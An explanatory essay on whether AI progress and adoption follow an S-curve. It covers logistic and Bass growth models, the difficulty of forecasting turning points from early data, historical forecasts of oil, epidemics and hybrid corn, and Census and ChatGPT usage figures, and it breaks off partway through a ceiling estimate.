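# Is AI progress an S-curve, and can a turning point be told from a burst of investment?

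## Exponentials, S-curves and what "knee" means

Many things grow along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off towards some limit. Epidemics often grow this way, as do animal populations on limited land and the number of users of a new product. People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is improving along such a curve. By several measures AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than before, and over the same period companies have spent far more on building them. The faster pace could be the steep middle of an S-curve that will soon flatten. It could be a lasting change of pace, which many writers call a "knee" in the curve. Or it could come from a burst of investment, meaning a rise in spending that speeds up measured progress while it lasts but cannot continue at the same rate. These possibilities can look alike on a chart, and people who argue about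 them often use the same words for different things.

### Exponential and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. In symbols,

y′ = k·y

where y is the quantity, y′ is its rate of change and k is the growth rate. The solution is y(t) = y₀·e^(kt), with y₀ the starting value. On a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100, exponential growth is a straight line, and a larger k makes the line steeper.

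The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, adds a brake:

y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues call the bracket the damping term in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). While y is small next to L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis puts the same law in words in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), where he says that the rate of growth is proportional to both the growth already accomplished and the growth that remains. For example, a new product sells faster as more owners recommend it, but sales slow as fewer people are left without one.

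The solution is

y(t) = L / (1 + A·e^(−kt)), with A = (L − y₀)/y₀

The inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing, comes when y reaches half the ceiling, at time ln(A)/k. Take k = 1 a year, a ceiling of 100 and a starting value of 1, so that A is 99. (With k = 1 an unhindered quantity multiplies by e, about 2.72, every year.)

| Year | Logistic curve | Growth over the year | Exponential with the same k |
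|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 167% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 160% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 143% | 20.1 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 111% | 54.6 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 69% | 148.4 |
| 6 | 80.3 | 34% | 403.4 |

The inflection point falls at 4.6 years. For the first two years the curves are nearly the same, and any noise in the measurements would hide the difference. Modis reckons that most readers would accept a gap of 15% as significant. He calculates that the exponential is that far above the logistic curve once the logistic reaches 13% of its ceiling, with about a sevenfold rise still to come. That calculation assumes the ceiling is known, but Sandberg and colleagues show that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate k and very little about the ceiling L.

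The table also shows two measures of "speeding up" that are easy to confuse. The yearly gain rises from 1.7 units in the first year to 24 in the fifth, while the percentage growth rate falls every year.

### Three meanings of "knee"

The most popular meaning of "knee" is the point on a linear chart where an exponential seems to turn upward after looking nearly flat. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defined the "knee of the curve" as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable" and marked one on a linear plot. He claimed that information technology was just then reaching it.

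But the position of the bend depends on the height of the chart. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a reader notices it once it reaches a twentieth of the chart's height. On a ten-year chart with its top at about a thousand, that happens in year 5.7. On a twenty-year chart with its top at about a million, it happens in year 15.7. In both cases the "knee" sits 4.3 years before the right-hand edge, as it would on any chart drawn this way. The blogger amitp (2005) objected, in the year the book came out, that the knee of an exponential always appears to have happened recently. Modis adds that the knee disappears on a logarithmic plot, where the curve becomes a straight line.

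Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the effect accurately in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he wrote that the curve of technological progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". If that is right, the steepness ahead is not evidence that the present moment is special, because it would have looked just as steep from any earlier year.

In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil grants that an exponential curve looks identical at every stage, and places the turning point in its consequences. When the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the curve had the same shape as in earlier doublings, but the effect on the world was far larger. This is a reasonable claim about when a technology starts to matter to people, but it doesn't show whether the technology has begun to improve faster.

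A logistic curve does have a bend that stays in the same place when someone redraws the axis. This is the point of greatest acceleration, where the yearly gain is growing fastest. Differentiating the logistic equation twice and setting the result to zero gives 1 − 6p + 6p² = 0, where p is the share of the ceiling reached. The smaller solution is p = (3 − √3)/6, or 21% of the ceiling, and the curve passes it 1.317/k before the inflection point. In the example above, that is a level of 21, after 3.3 years. For a quantity that at first doubles every year (k = 0.69), the inflection would follow 1.9 years later. A knee of this sort would therefore be a sign of a coming slowdown, which is close to the opposite of what Kurzweil meant by the word, and finding it requires knowing the ceiling.

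The remaining meaning of "knee" is a lasting break in the growth rate, where the line on a logarithmic scale turns steeper and stays steeper. Rescaling the axis does not affect it, because percentages do not depend on units. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Kurzweil had expected a straight line on the logarithmic plot but found one that curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year after that, equivalent to annual growth of 26%, then 41%, then 100%. Only a break of this kind is a change of pace, so the word "knee" is best kept for it.

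### Why a single S-curve never bends upward on a logarithmic scale

Dividing the logistic equation by y gives the percentage growth rate:

y′/y = k·(1 − y/L)

The right-hand side falls as y rises, so on a logarithmic scale a logistic curve starts out almost straight and then bends downward. Sandberg and colleagues define a wider family of S-curves by allowing any damping term that decreases as y grows, and the percentage growth rate also falls for all of these curves.

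If a logarithmic plot of AI progress bends upward and stays up, a single S-curve with fixed k and L cannot fully describe it. Either a new curve has been added on top of the old one, or input has increased.

Aircraft speed records show how a new technology can start a new curve. Propeller aircraft ran into a limit as their blade tips neared the speed of sound, and the record flattened. Jet engines did not share that limit, and the record climbed again until 1976. It has not been broken since. Only the best performer counts towards a record, so the change comes when the new technology overtakes the old. The new curve shows up more gradually in a total, such as all the units in use. Suppose an old technology has stalled at 100 units and a new one starts at 1 unit, with k = 1 and a ceiling of 10,000. The total grows at a rate of about 1% a year at the start, 17% after three years, 59% after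 five and 82% after seven, before it slows again. The total bends clearly upward even though the new technology's percentage growth falls throughout.

Kurzweil built his theory on stacks of S-curves. In his account, each method of computing provides exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth method, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, also writes that a large S-curve can be decomposed into a cascade of smaller ones, and that the handover is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete and the old one about 90%. But Modis holds that the small curves sit inside a larger S-curve that also saturates, whereas Kurzweil concedes that limits exist but places them so far off that they make no practical difference.

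Mathematics alone does not settle that dispute, which depends on where the outer ceiling lies. Modis's test for whether to expect a ceiling at all is whether something that can multiply has a niche of finite size to fill or, failing that, whether the data already fit a large section of an S-curve. The use of AI passes easily because the number of people and firms is finite, but it is much less clear what the niche would be for the abilities of AI systems. *The Myth of S-Curves*, an article for managers in the magazine *Effective Executive*, raises a more basic doubt by warning that most technologies show no S-shaped performance curve, and that several show fresh growth after a period of little or no improvement.

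### Performance against effort, and against time

The other way to get an upward bend is to increase input, which needs no new technology. A model by the management consultant Richard Foster is useful here because it puts research effort on the horizontal axis instead of time. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the return on research within a given physical design first rises and then declines, because physical limits eventually constrain performance. The power of the wind limited sailing ships, and transmission capacity limited copper wire. The same slides include a warning that the curve "is not a magic forecasting tool".

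A chart against time mixes two things together. If P is performance and E is the total effort so far, then

(gain per year) = (gain per unit of effort) × (effort per year)

On the upper half of Foster's curve, the gain per unit of effort falls. The gain per year can still rise if effort per year rises faster than the gain per unit falls. The logistic curve from the earlier table shows this if its horizontal axis measures units of effort. The example starts at 5 units, past the inflection point, where performance is 60. Yearly effort then doubles twice and falls back.

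| Year | Effort in the year | Performance at its end | Gain in the year | Gain per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 65.8 | 5.8 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 89.6 | 13.6 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 91.7 | 2.1 | 8 |

Plotted against time, progress accelerates for three years. Even the percentage growth rises, from 10% to 18% a year, so the plot also bends upward on a logarithmic scale. A burst of investment can produce this trend even while the technology is approaching its ceiling. In the fourth year, when effort returns to its old level, the gain is about a third of the first year's. The last column distinguishes the burst from a new curve, which would have raised the gain per unit of effort. The burst only moved the technology along the old curve sooner.

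In practice the separation is less clean. Effort in AI can mean money, researchers' hours or computing power, and the answer may differ between them. A rise in effort also need not be temporary. *Rate of Technological Improvement* (1979) cites a model by Starr and Rudman in which the speed of a technology's growth depends on its potential payoff, the priority society gives it and the resources available. Similarly, in Kurzweil's theory, a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises its growth rate. If revenue from better AI funds further development, higher spending can support a genuine knee. If the money comes from investors who expect returns that do not arrive, the same spending produces the pattern in the table above, but a progress chart looks the same in both cases until the money stops.

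### What the AI measures can show

The choice of measure can also create an S-curve or hide one. Most AI tests, known as benchmarks, report the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. This percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, so scores on a benchmark that starts too hard and ends up too easy will trace some kind of S, whatever the shape of the underlying progress.

The time horizon avoids that ceiling. This measure, from the AI-testing research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning engineering, and runs each model around eight times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the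 human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports a stricter version at 80%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

The same fit helps explain why percentage scores bend. If a model's odds of success on a task that takes a human eight hours double whenever its horizon doubles, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds 11% of the time. As the horizon doubles to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, the success rate rises to 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89%. When those doublings come at regular intervals, the horizon grows at a constant exponential rate, but the score still accelerates, passes an inflection point and flattens. A real benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, which stretches the S-curve without removing it. A flattening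 benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is flattening, and a sudden jump is equally weak evidence of a knee.

The time horizon has no built-in maximum, but it can only be as good as the tasks behind it, and METR has little data to fit a curve to when a model solves nearly all of them. The other widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Import AI 458* that it covers more than 40. Combining benchmarks helps because harder tests can still separate models that score near the maximum on easier ones. ECI points have no everyday meaning and no natural zero, so a 10% higher score does not mean that a model is 10% more capable. Analysts can instead compare points gained per year. A knee in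 the ECI is therefore a lasting rise in points per year on a linear axis, whereas a knee in the time horizon is a lasting fall in its doubling time.

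## Why the turning point of an S-curve cannot be read in advance

If AI progress follows an S-curve, fitting a logistic curve to the measurements so far is unlikely to date the turning point, or inflection, reliably while it still lies ahead. Forecasters have fitted such curves to oil, epidemics and the spread of new products. The curves usually match the past well but make poor forecasts when fitted before the inflection. Sandberg and colleagues attribute this to the early data, which contain very little information about the ceiling.

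### Early growth and the ceiling

Suppose one forecaster believes that the ceiling is 100 and another believes that it is 1,000. From the damping term, 1 − y/L, they should expect these growth rates:

| Level reached | Growth rate if the ceiling is 100 | Growth rate if the ceiling is 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95k | 0.995k | 0.045k |
| 20 | 0.80k | 0.98k | 0.18k |
| 50 | 0.50k | 0.95k | 0.45k |

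If k = 1 a year and each measurement has a random error of 5%, a year's growth, calculated from the ratio of two measurements, has an error of about 7 percentage points (√2 × 5%). At a level of 5, the two forecasters differ by 4.5 points, which is less than the error, so one year's growth can't show who is right. At a level of 50 they differ by 45 points, more than six times the error, and one year's growth is enough, but a curve with a ceiling of 100 has by then reached its inflection point.

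Averaging ten independent pairs of measurements would cut the error to about 2 points, enough to tell 0.95 from 0.995 if the forecaster already knew k. But k usually has to be estimated from the same data, and a ceiling of 100 with k = 1.047 gives the same growth at level 5 as a ceiling of 1,000 with k = 1. To tell these apart, the forecaster must measure how much the growth rate has fallen. Between levels 1 and 5, it falls by 0.04k under the lower ceiling and by 0.004k under the higher one.

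Errors that stay the same size at every level make a turning point harder to detect than errors proportional to the level, because they distort the small early values most. For example, a logistic curve with k = 1 and a ceiling of 100 stays within 2 points of the exponential 51·e^(0.69t) until its turning point, where t is the number of years from that point. If the measurements are off by a couple of points either way, a logistic curve that has just reached its turning point looks the same as an exponential, which never has one.

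### When even perfect data are not enough

These calculations assume that the brake is logistic, and nothing guarantees that. Writing the damping term as H(y), so that y′ = k·H(y)·y, Sandberg and colleagues give this family as an example:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H equals 1 and the curve is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls in a straight line to zero. With a ceiling of 100, H is 0.8 at level 60 and 0.5 at level 75. Up to level 50, this curve is identical to the curve for a ceiling of 1,000 or a million, so even infinitely many error-free measurements below that level could not be used to distinguish the ceilings. The inflection comes at exactly half the ceiling, when H starts to fall. The yearly gain grows exponentially until then and shrinks afterwards, with no gradual slowing beforehand to give warning.

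Growth up to the inflection point does not determine the ceiling either. Sandberg and colleagues draw curves that follow the same logistic path up to level 50, where they all inflect. The curves' damping terms then fall at different speeds, so the ceilings are 100, 83, 75 and 67.

The factors that limit growth could quite plausibly take effect only late. Textbooks on the adoption of technology divide buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early and a late majority, and laggards. If these groups behave differently, a forecaster cannot use sales to the first two to predict how many of the rest will buy. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an infection in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. In one version, 80% of the large group and 30% of the small group were immune. In the other, nobody in the large group and 10% of the small group were immune, but the infection took ten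 days instead of one to become contagious in the large group. The case counts matched for about 18 days and then diverged sharply, so a forecast based only on the counts from those 18 days would have been the same for both.

Technology forecasters were already concerned about which curve to choose. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection occurs. They then generated artificial data from known models and tested whether the usual statistics could identify the right one. They could narrow the choice to a class more easily than they could identify the best model, and a close fit to past data was not an adequate guide. They therefore combined the forecasts of several models.

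### Why the fitted turning point is so often "now"

A forecaster who fits a logistic curve too early tends to place the turning point close to the day of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic person by person and fitted logistic curves to the running total of cases on successive days. The real inflection came at about day 20, but until then the fitted inflection stayed close to whatever day they made the forecast.

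This happens because the estimated ceiling tends towards twice the current level. The current level is the only scale the data provide, so doubling it is not an absurd guess. But on a logistic curve, a ceiling of twice the current level means the inflection is today. Sandberg and colleagues point out that an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so we are unlikely to be at the halfway level. With k = 1 per year, a logistic curve passes from 40% to 60% of its ceiling in about ten months.

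The problem remains even when the data come from a logistic curve. To demonstrate this, one can pick such a curve, add random errors to points along it, and refit as each new point arrives. The fitted curve is far off during the exponential phase and still wrong along the nearly straight middle. It settles only once the points begin to level off.

In 2018, Daly and colleagues published a method for measuring how strongly a growth model responds to each of its parameters. Sandberg and colleagues report that early values on an S-curve respond strongly to the growth rate, k, and hardly at all to the ceiling, L. After the inflection, the data become informative about L but not about k. The information needed to date the turning point therefore arrives at about the same time as the turning point.

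Forecasters can be confident of a turning point sooner in some cases than in others. During the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, new cases slowed, picked up again and slowed a second time. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-curves to the counts and found that this method could detect the turning points 5 to 10 days after they happened. The second wave's turning point was on 24 May. Data up to 25 May gave an estimated final total of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247, and by 6 June the estimate had settled at 249. The earlier estimate was about 10% too low, which is respectable one day after the turning point, though the true total seems to have been just above the stated range.

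### Forecasts of oil, epidemics and solar power

Oil production looks like a good candidate for an S-curve. The amount in the ground is finite, the production records are long, and output from individual regions has often risen and fallen in a bell shape, which corresponds to an S-curve in the total extracted so far. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 in the world as a whole. Many others later predicted that the world peak was close. When Sandberg and colleagues reviewed these predictions in 2021, world output had gone on rising past the dates that had already come due. (Not all of the predictions came from fitted curves.)

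Epidemics also have a fixed upper limit, since a disease cannot infect more people than there are. In July 2020 Wang and colleagues used a logistic model with machine learning to predict that COVID-19 would peak in late October and infect 14.12 million people worldwide. By 2021 the count was at least ten times their forecast. Part of the gap came from later waves, which a single S-curve cannot represent. Logistic curves fitted after the fact to the first Chinese outbreaks did work well.

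*The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) examined Spain's first COVID-19 wave with a model in which people enter and leave confinement. Strong confinement makes the epidemic shrink. With weaker confinement, growth slows but then settles into a second, slower exponential. The case curve bends either way, so the bend does not show which is happening. With the median values fitted to Spain, active cases would at first double in less than two days. Under lockdown they would double about once a month, and would keep growing until the virus began to run out of people to infect.

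Using data up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues estimated a 26% chance that Spain's COVID-19 epidemic would peak under the existing measures. The government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, a decision that no curve fitted to the earlier data could have included, and the epidemic peaked around 18 April. Forecasts also diverged widely when the team fitted its model to the growth phase of error-free data generated by that same model, so poor data and new policies were not the whole problem. Even after the real peak had passed, the team could date the end of the wave only to within about three months. Similarly, a slowdown in AI progress could be the start of a slower exponential rather than the turning point of an S-curve.

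The International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook repeatedly projected that the pace of new solar installation would level off or dip slightly, but actual installation kept growing. Scott Alexander reproduces A. E. Hoekstra's chart of these projections in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He compares them with the United Nations' repeated, mistaken projections that the decline in some countries' birth rates was about to ease. The first example on his list is an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to AI time horizons in early 2026.

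Alexander chose these cases to illustrate one kind of error, so they cannot show how common it is. Forecasters also extend trends past real ceilings. Anyone who extrapolated the rise in the aircraft speed record in 1976 would have been wrong for the next fifty years. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that forecasts of US cases missed a large decline in January 2021. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* found that forecasts for Australia tended to overshoot the peaks. Research on COVID-19 deaths found that forecasts were too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Past failures to predict when a trend would level off are therefore not evidence that a trend will continue.

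### Knowing what sets the limit

Sandberg and colleagues' main advice is to bring in knowledge from outside the data series. For an idealised epidemic in a population of P people, the total infected when herd immunity stops the growth is

L = P·(1 − 1/R₀)

where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. This gives a ceiling without any curve fitting, but R₀ is itself very uncertain in the early weeks of a new disease. An R₀ of 1.5 implies that a third of the population will be infected, and an R₀ of 3 implies two thirds.

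Knowing when a turning point is likely can also help. Mosquitoes carry the Zika virus, and in Brazil their numbers are low from May each year. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* used this pattern to infer that the outbreak of 2015 to 2016 would probably turn before May. Estimates of the final number of cases improved as the assumed turning point came closer to the real one. Without such knowledge, the estimates converged only when the data extended slightly beyond the turning point.

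Sandberg and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know k. They estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in its first half, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when they had to estimate k too, and 1.04 when they used its true value, though using the true value made the individual estimates slightly more scattered. The test was also lenient, because before seeing any data the method treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the middle of that range is the right answer.

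Some simpler rules exist, but they need a known ceiling or a guess about how the brake on growth behaves. One group of COVID-19 modellers suggested that forecasts become reliable once the total passes a third of the ceiling. This rule is little use if the ceiling comes from the same fit, and the group's own ceiling estimates turned out far too low. Modis suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues would generally treat a ceiling estimated before the inflection as a lower bound. But if the brake is strong at first and then eases, the estimate should count as an upper bound.

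The oil forecasts show that knowing a limit exists is not enough. Hubbert and his successors knew that oil was finite, but they also needed to know how much of it producers would eventually find worth extracting. AI forecasters similarly have only part of the information they need. Alexander observes that they understand how data centres work and what they cost to build. They don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why larger models trained on more data keep improving so regularly. They can use what they know to estimate how long companies can keep adding computing power, but not to set a ceiling on what the resulting systems can do.

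### Stating wide intervals

Forecasters who cannot identify the turning point can still give a range, and a 95% interval should contain the eventual result 95% of the time. Lopez and colleagues tested this on about 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the results. Only one team's intervals reached 90% coverage at all three levels studied (national, state and county). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the forecasts in December 2021.

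Influenza forecasters did better, although almost all of their models were still overconfident. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that, in the second season, the 95% intervals of a combined forecast of US hospital admissions contained 86% of results one week ahead but only 78% four weeks ahead. Accuracy fell when admissions were changing quickly.

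The Australian forecasts show both the benefit and the drawback of wider ranges. They predicted peaks that were too high in the autumn of 2022, but the actual peaks still fell within the intervals. One forecast for the state of Victoria had an extremely broad interval because the combination included a single very uncertain model that was consistent with the data. The interval fairly reflected how little was known, but it was too broad to be of much use to a hospital planner. All of these forecasts covered at most a few weeks, while most arguments about AI concern years.

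### Assuming that a trend will last about as long again

Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for a trend that nobody understands. Under this law, a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He uses 2019 as the start of the current era of AI scaling, in which developers improve models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. The era has lasted seven years so far, so the law predicts about seven more. He puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

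The number follows from a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. In Gott's rule, the chance that something lasts for at least Y times its present age from now on is 1/(1 + Y). For two more years after seven, Y is 2/7, so

chance of lasting at least two more years = 1/(1 + 2/7) = 7/9 = 78%

and the chance of ending sooner is 2/9, or 22%. Gott likes to state 95% intervals, which run from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, the interval is from about nine weeks to 273 years.

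Gott justified the rule by saying that observers have no reason to think the present is a special moment in the life of what they observe. He conceived it at the Berlin Wall, where he gave even odds that the Wall would stand for between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later. Caves (2000) rejected Gott's reasoning in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, and Caves (2008) explains the objection more simply in a second paper with the same title. In a large collection of things observed at random moments, half will be in the first half of their lives, but this holds only while the observer does not know their ages. Once someone knows that a particular thing is seven years old, the chance that it lasts to nine is the share of things reaching seven that also reach nine. That share depends entirely on the distribution of lifetimes, which the observer has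 to assume.

Gott's formula is correct if the chance of surviving beyond any age is inversely proportional to that age. This is one case of a Pareto distribution, and Alexander acknowledges that he is assuming such a distribution without knowing what it would mean for AI. Other assumptions give different answers. For example, if a trend has a constant 10% chance of ending each year, it has a 19% chance of ending within two years, however old it is.

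"About as long again" can refer to the median or the average remaining life. Under Gott's formula, the median is seven more years, but the average is infinite because a few things last for an enormously long time. If instead the average is seven years and the chance of survival falls with the square of age, the chance of lasting two more years is (7/9)², or 60%. The chance of ending within two years is then 40%, compared with 22% under Gott's formula.

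*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, cites Ord's 2023 argument that many different mechanisms produce this pattern. For that reason, the rule can still be a useful guide when people know little about lifetimes. Caves also accepts it for things with no identifiable time scale, but objects to using it when better information is available. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917 and next won it in 2005. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while assuming that each of the 30 clubs had an equal chance every year would have given them 26%.

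In AI, the result also depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. Alexander counts from 2019, but he also says the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed. The faster pace since 2024 is only about two years old, so the same formula gives it a 50% chance of ending within another two. AI also has identifiable time scales, such as how long companies need to build data centres and how long investors will wait for a return.

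## How many people and firms use AI

There is more reason to expect a logistic curve in the spread of AI than in its abilities, because the number of possible users is finite. Economists have also tracked older technologies from the first buyers to the last, so they know what a completed adoption curve looks like.

### Hybrid corn

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers switched from ordinary corn to hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. Iowa's farmers planted hybrids on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90% in 1940. Other states started later and moved more slowly. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each of 31 states and reduced each curve to three numbers. The origin is the date when hybrids reached 10%, the slope is the growth rate k, and the ceiling L is the share of the acreage at which the curve levels off.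 These are some of his results, with the slope converted into years:

| State | Origin | Years from 12% to 88% of the ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 3.9 | 100% |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 6.4 | 97% |
| Texas | 1944 | 7.2 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 8.9 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 7.8 | 80% |

Profit largely explained all three numbers, according to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960). Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected to sell the most seed. Southern farmers adopted late partly because good hybrids didn't reach them until the mid-1940s. The slope depended on how much farmers gained. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more bushels per acre and switched faster. The ceiling was low where many farmers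 stood to lose money. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated fields, and their share levelled off at 30 to 60%.

Griliches had the advantage of looking back, with data from about 5% to 95% of each ceiling. He found each ceiling by trying values on special graph paper until the points formed a straight line. Even so, his ceilings were least settled where adoption was still under way. In 1957 he put the ceiling at 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi, but by 1960 he expected the South as a whole to level off at about 70 to 80%. He warned that a ceiling "is not unique or constant", because better hybrids or a better market for corn would move it.

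Four decades later, Griliches (1998) wrote in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* that he had not been entirely happy with a curve driven only by time. He had also tried a model in which farmers responded to the rising quality and falling price of the seed. His objection is stronger for AI, because developers change the quality and price of their models several times a year.

### The Bass model

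A logistic curve can't start from zero, because its growth depends on the users it already has. The marketing researcher Frank Bass dealt with this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by adding people who buy without waiting for anyone else. In the notation of the logistic equation, his model is

y′ = (p + q·y/L)·(L − y)

Here y is the number of people who have bought so far, L is the number who ever will, and L − y is the number who have yet to buy. Each of them has a chance p per year of buying on their own initiative. The term q·y/L adds the influence of earlier buyers, which grows as more people buy. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic equation with k = q.

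New purchases peak when the share of eventual buyers who have bought reaches 1/2 − p/(2q), slightly before the halfway point. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, for example, 3.6% of eventual buyers buy in the first year, and purchases peak after six years, when 46% have bought. When Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables, it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. A forecaster working before the peak still has to estimate L, which is difficult.

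The model also counts first purchases, so its total can't fall. Most AI figures count people or firms that used AI in the past week or fortnight, so they can fall when users leave. They can level off because few potential users remain, or because as many users are leaving as joining.

### American firms and a changed question

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes. EIG, an American think tank, reports that the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 and 17.3% in November 2025.

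Most of that last jump comes from a change in the survey's wording. Until November the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a firm that uses it only to write advertisements or sort its accounts. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any business function". From September 2023 to September 2025 the share grew by about 64% a year. Two more months at that rate would have raised it from 10% to about 10.9%, so more than six of the seven points came from the new wording.

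The mistake becomes serious when someone joins the two series and calculates growth rates. By July 2026 the share had reached 22%.

| Comparison | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| Old question, September 2023 to September 2025 | 64% |
| Joined series, September 2025 to July 2026 | 158% |
| New question, November 2025 to July 2026 | 43% |

The joined series bends sharply in late 2025. Each question on its own suggests that percentage growth slowed, as it would on an S-curve. The slowdown is less certain than the table suggests, because the new question has a short record and the two questions measure different things. Poleg, who charts the series to August 2026, keeps the two wordings separate for this reason. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, gives 18% for November 2025 to January 2026, and starting from that number would lower the table's last figure to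 35%.

In the summer of 2025 the survey also showed a dip among firms with more than 250 employees, from about 14% to about 12%, which some commentators read as an early sign that adoption had peaked. But the share for all firms kept rising, to 10% in September, and estimates for large firms vary more from one survey to the next because there are few of them. The survey question changed soon afterwards, so we can't tell whether large firms would have recovered on the old measure. Using the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, and reports that use rose among firms with at least 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026. The 37% can't be compared with the earlier 12%, but the rise was measured with the same wording throughout, which makes a lasting retreat unlikely.

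The measured rate of AI use also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. In the Census working paper, the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use it.

The Census Bureau's survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have predicted adoption well without any curve. According to economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% expected to use it at the beginning of 2025, and actual use at the end of June matched. The following winter, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the survey found that share in July 2026. Firms know their own plans, which can't be read from past adoption rates. But their answers cover only the next half year and are little help in estimating the ceiling.

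### ChatGPT's weekly users

The best-known data series on individual use is OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) records Sam Altman saying on stage on 6 October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million at the company's developer day in November 2023. Willison also recorded a statement by the head of ChatGPT that put the count at 500 million at the end of March 2025. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) dates the figure of 1.2 billion to 29 September 2026.

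The growth rate over an interval is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, divided by the number of years between them.

| Interval | Years | Users (millions) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023 to 31 March 2025 | 1.40 | 100 to 500 | 1.15 |
| 31 March to 6 October 2025 | 0.52 | 500 to 800 | 0.91 |
| 6 October 2025 to 29 September 2026 | 0.98 | 800 to 1,200 | 0.41 |

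A logistic growth rate falls in a straight line as y rises and reaches zero at the ceiling. The midpoints of the last two intervals are 650 million and 1,000 million. Between them the growth rate falls by 0.495, or 0.00141 for each additional million users. At 1,000 million, 0.414 is left to lose, so

L = 1,000 + 0.414/0.00141 = about 1,290 million

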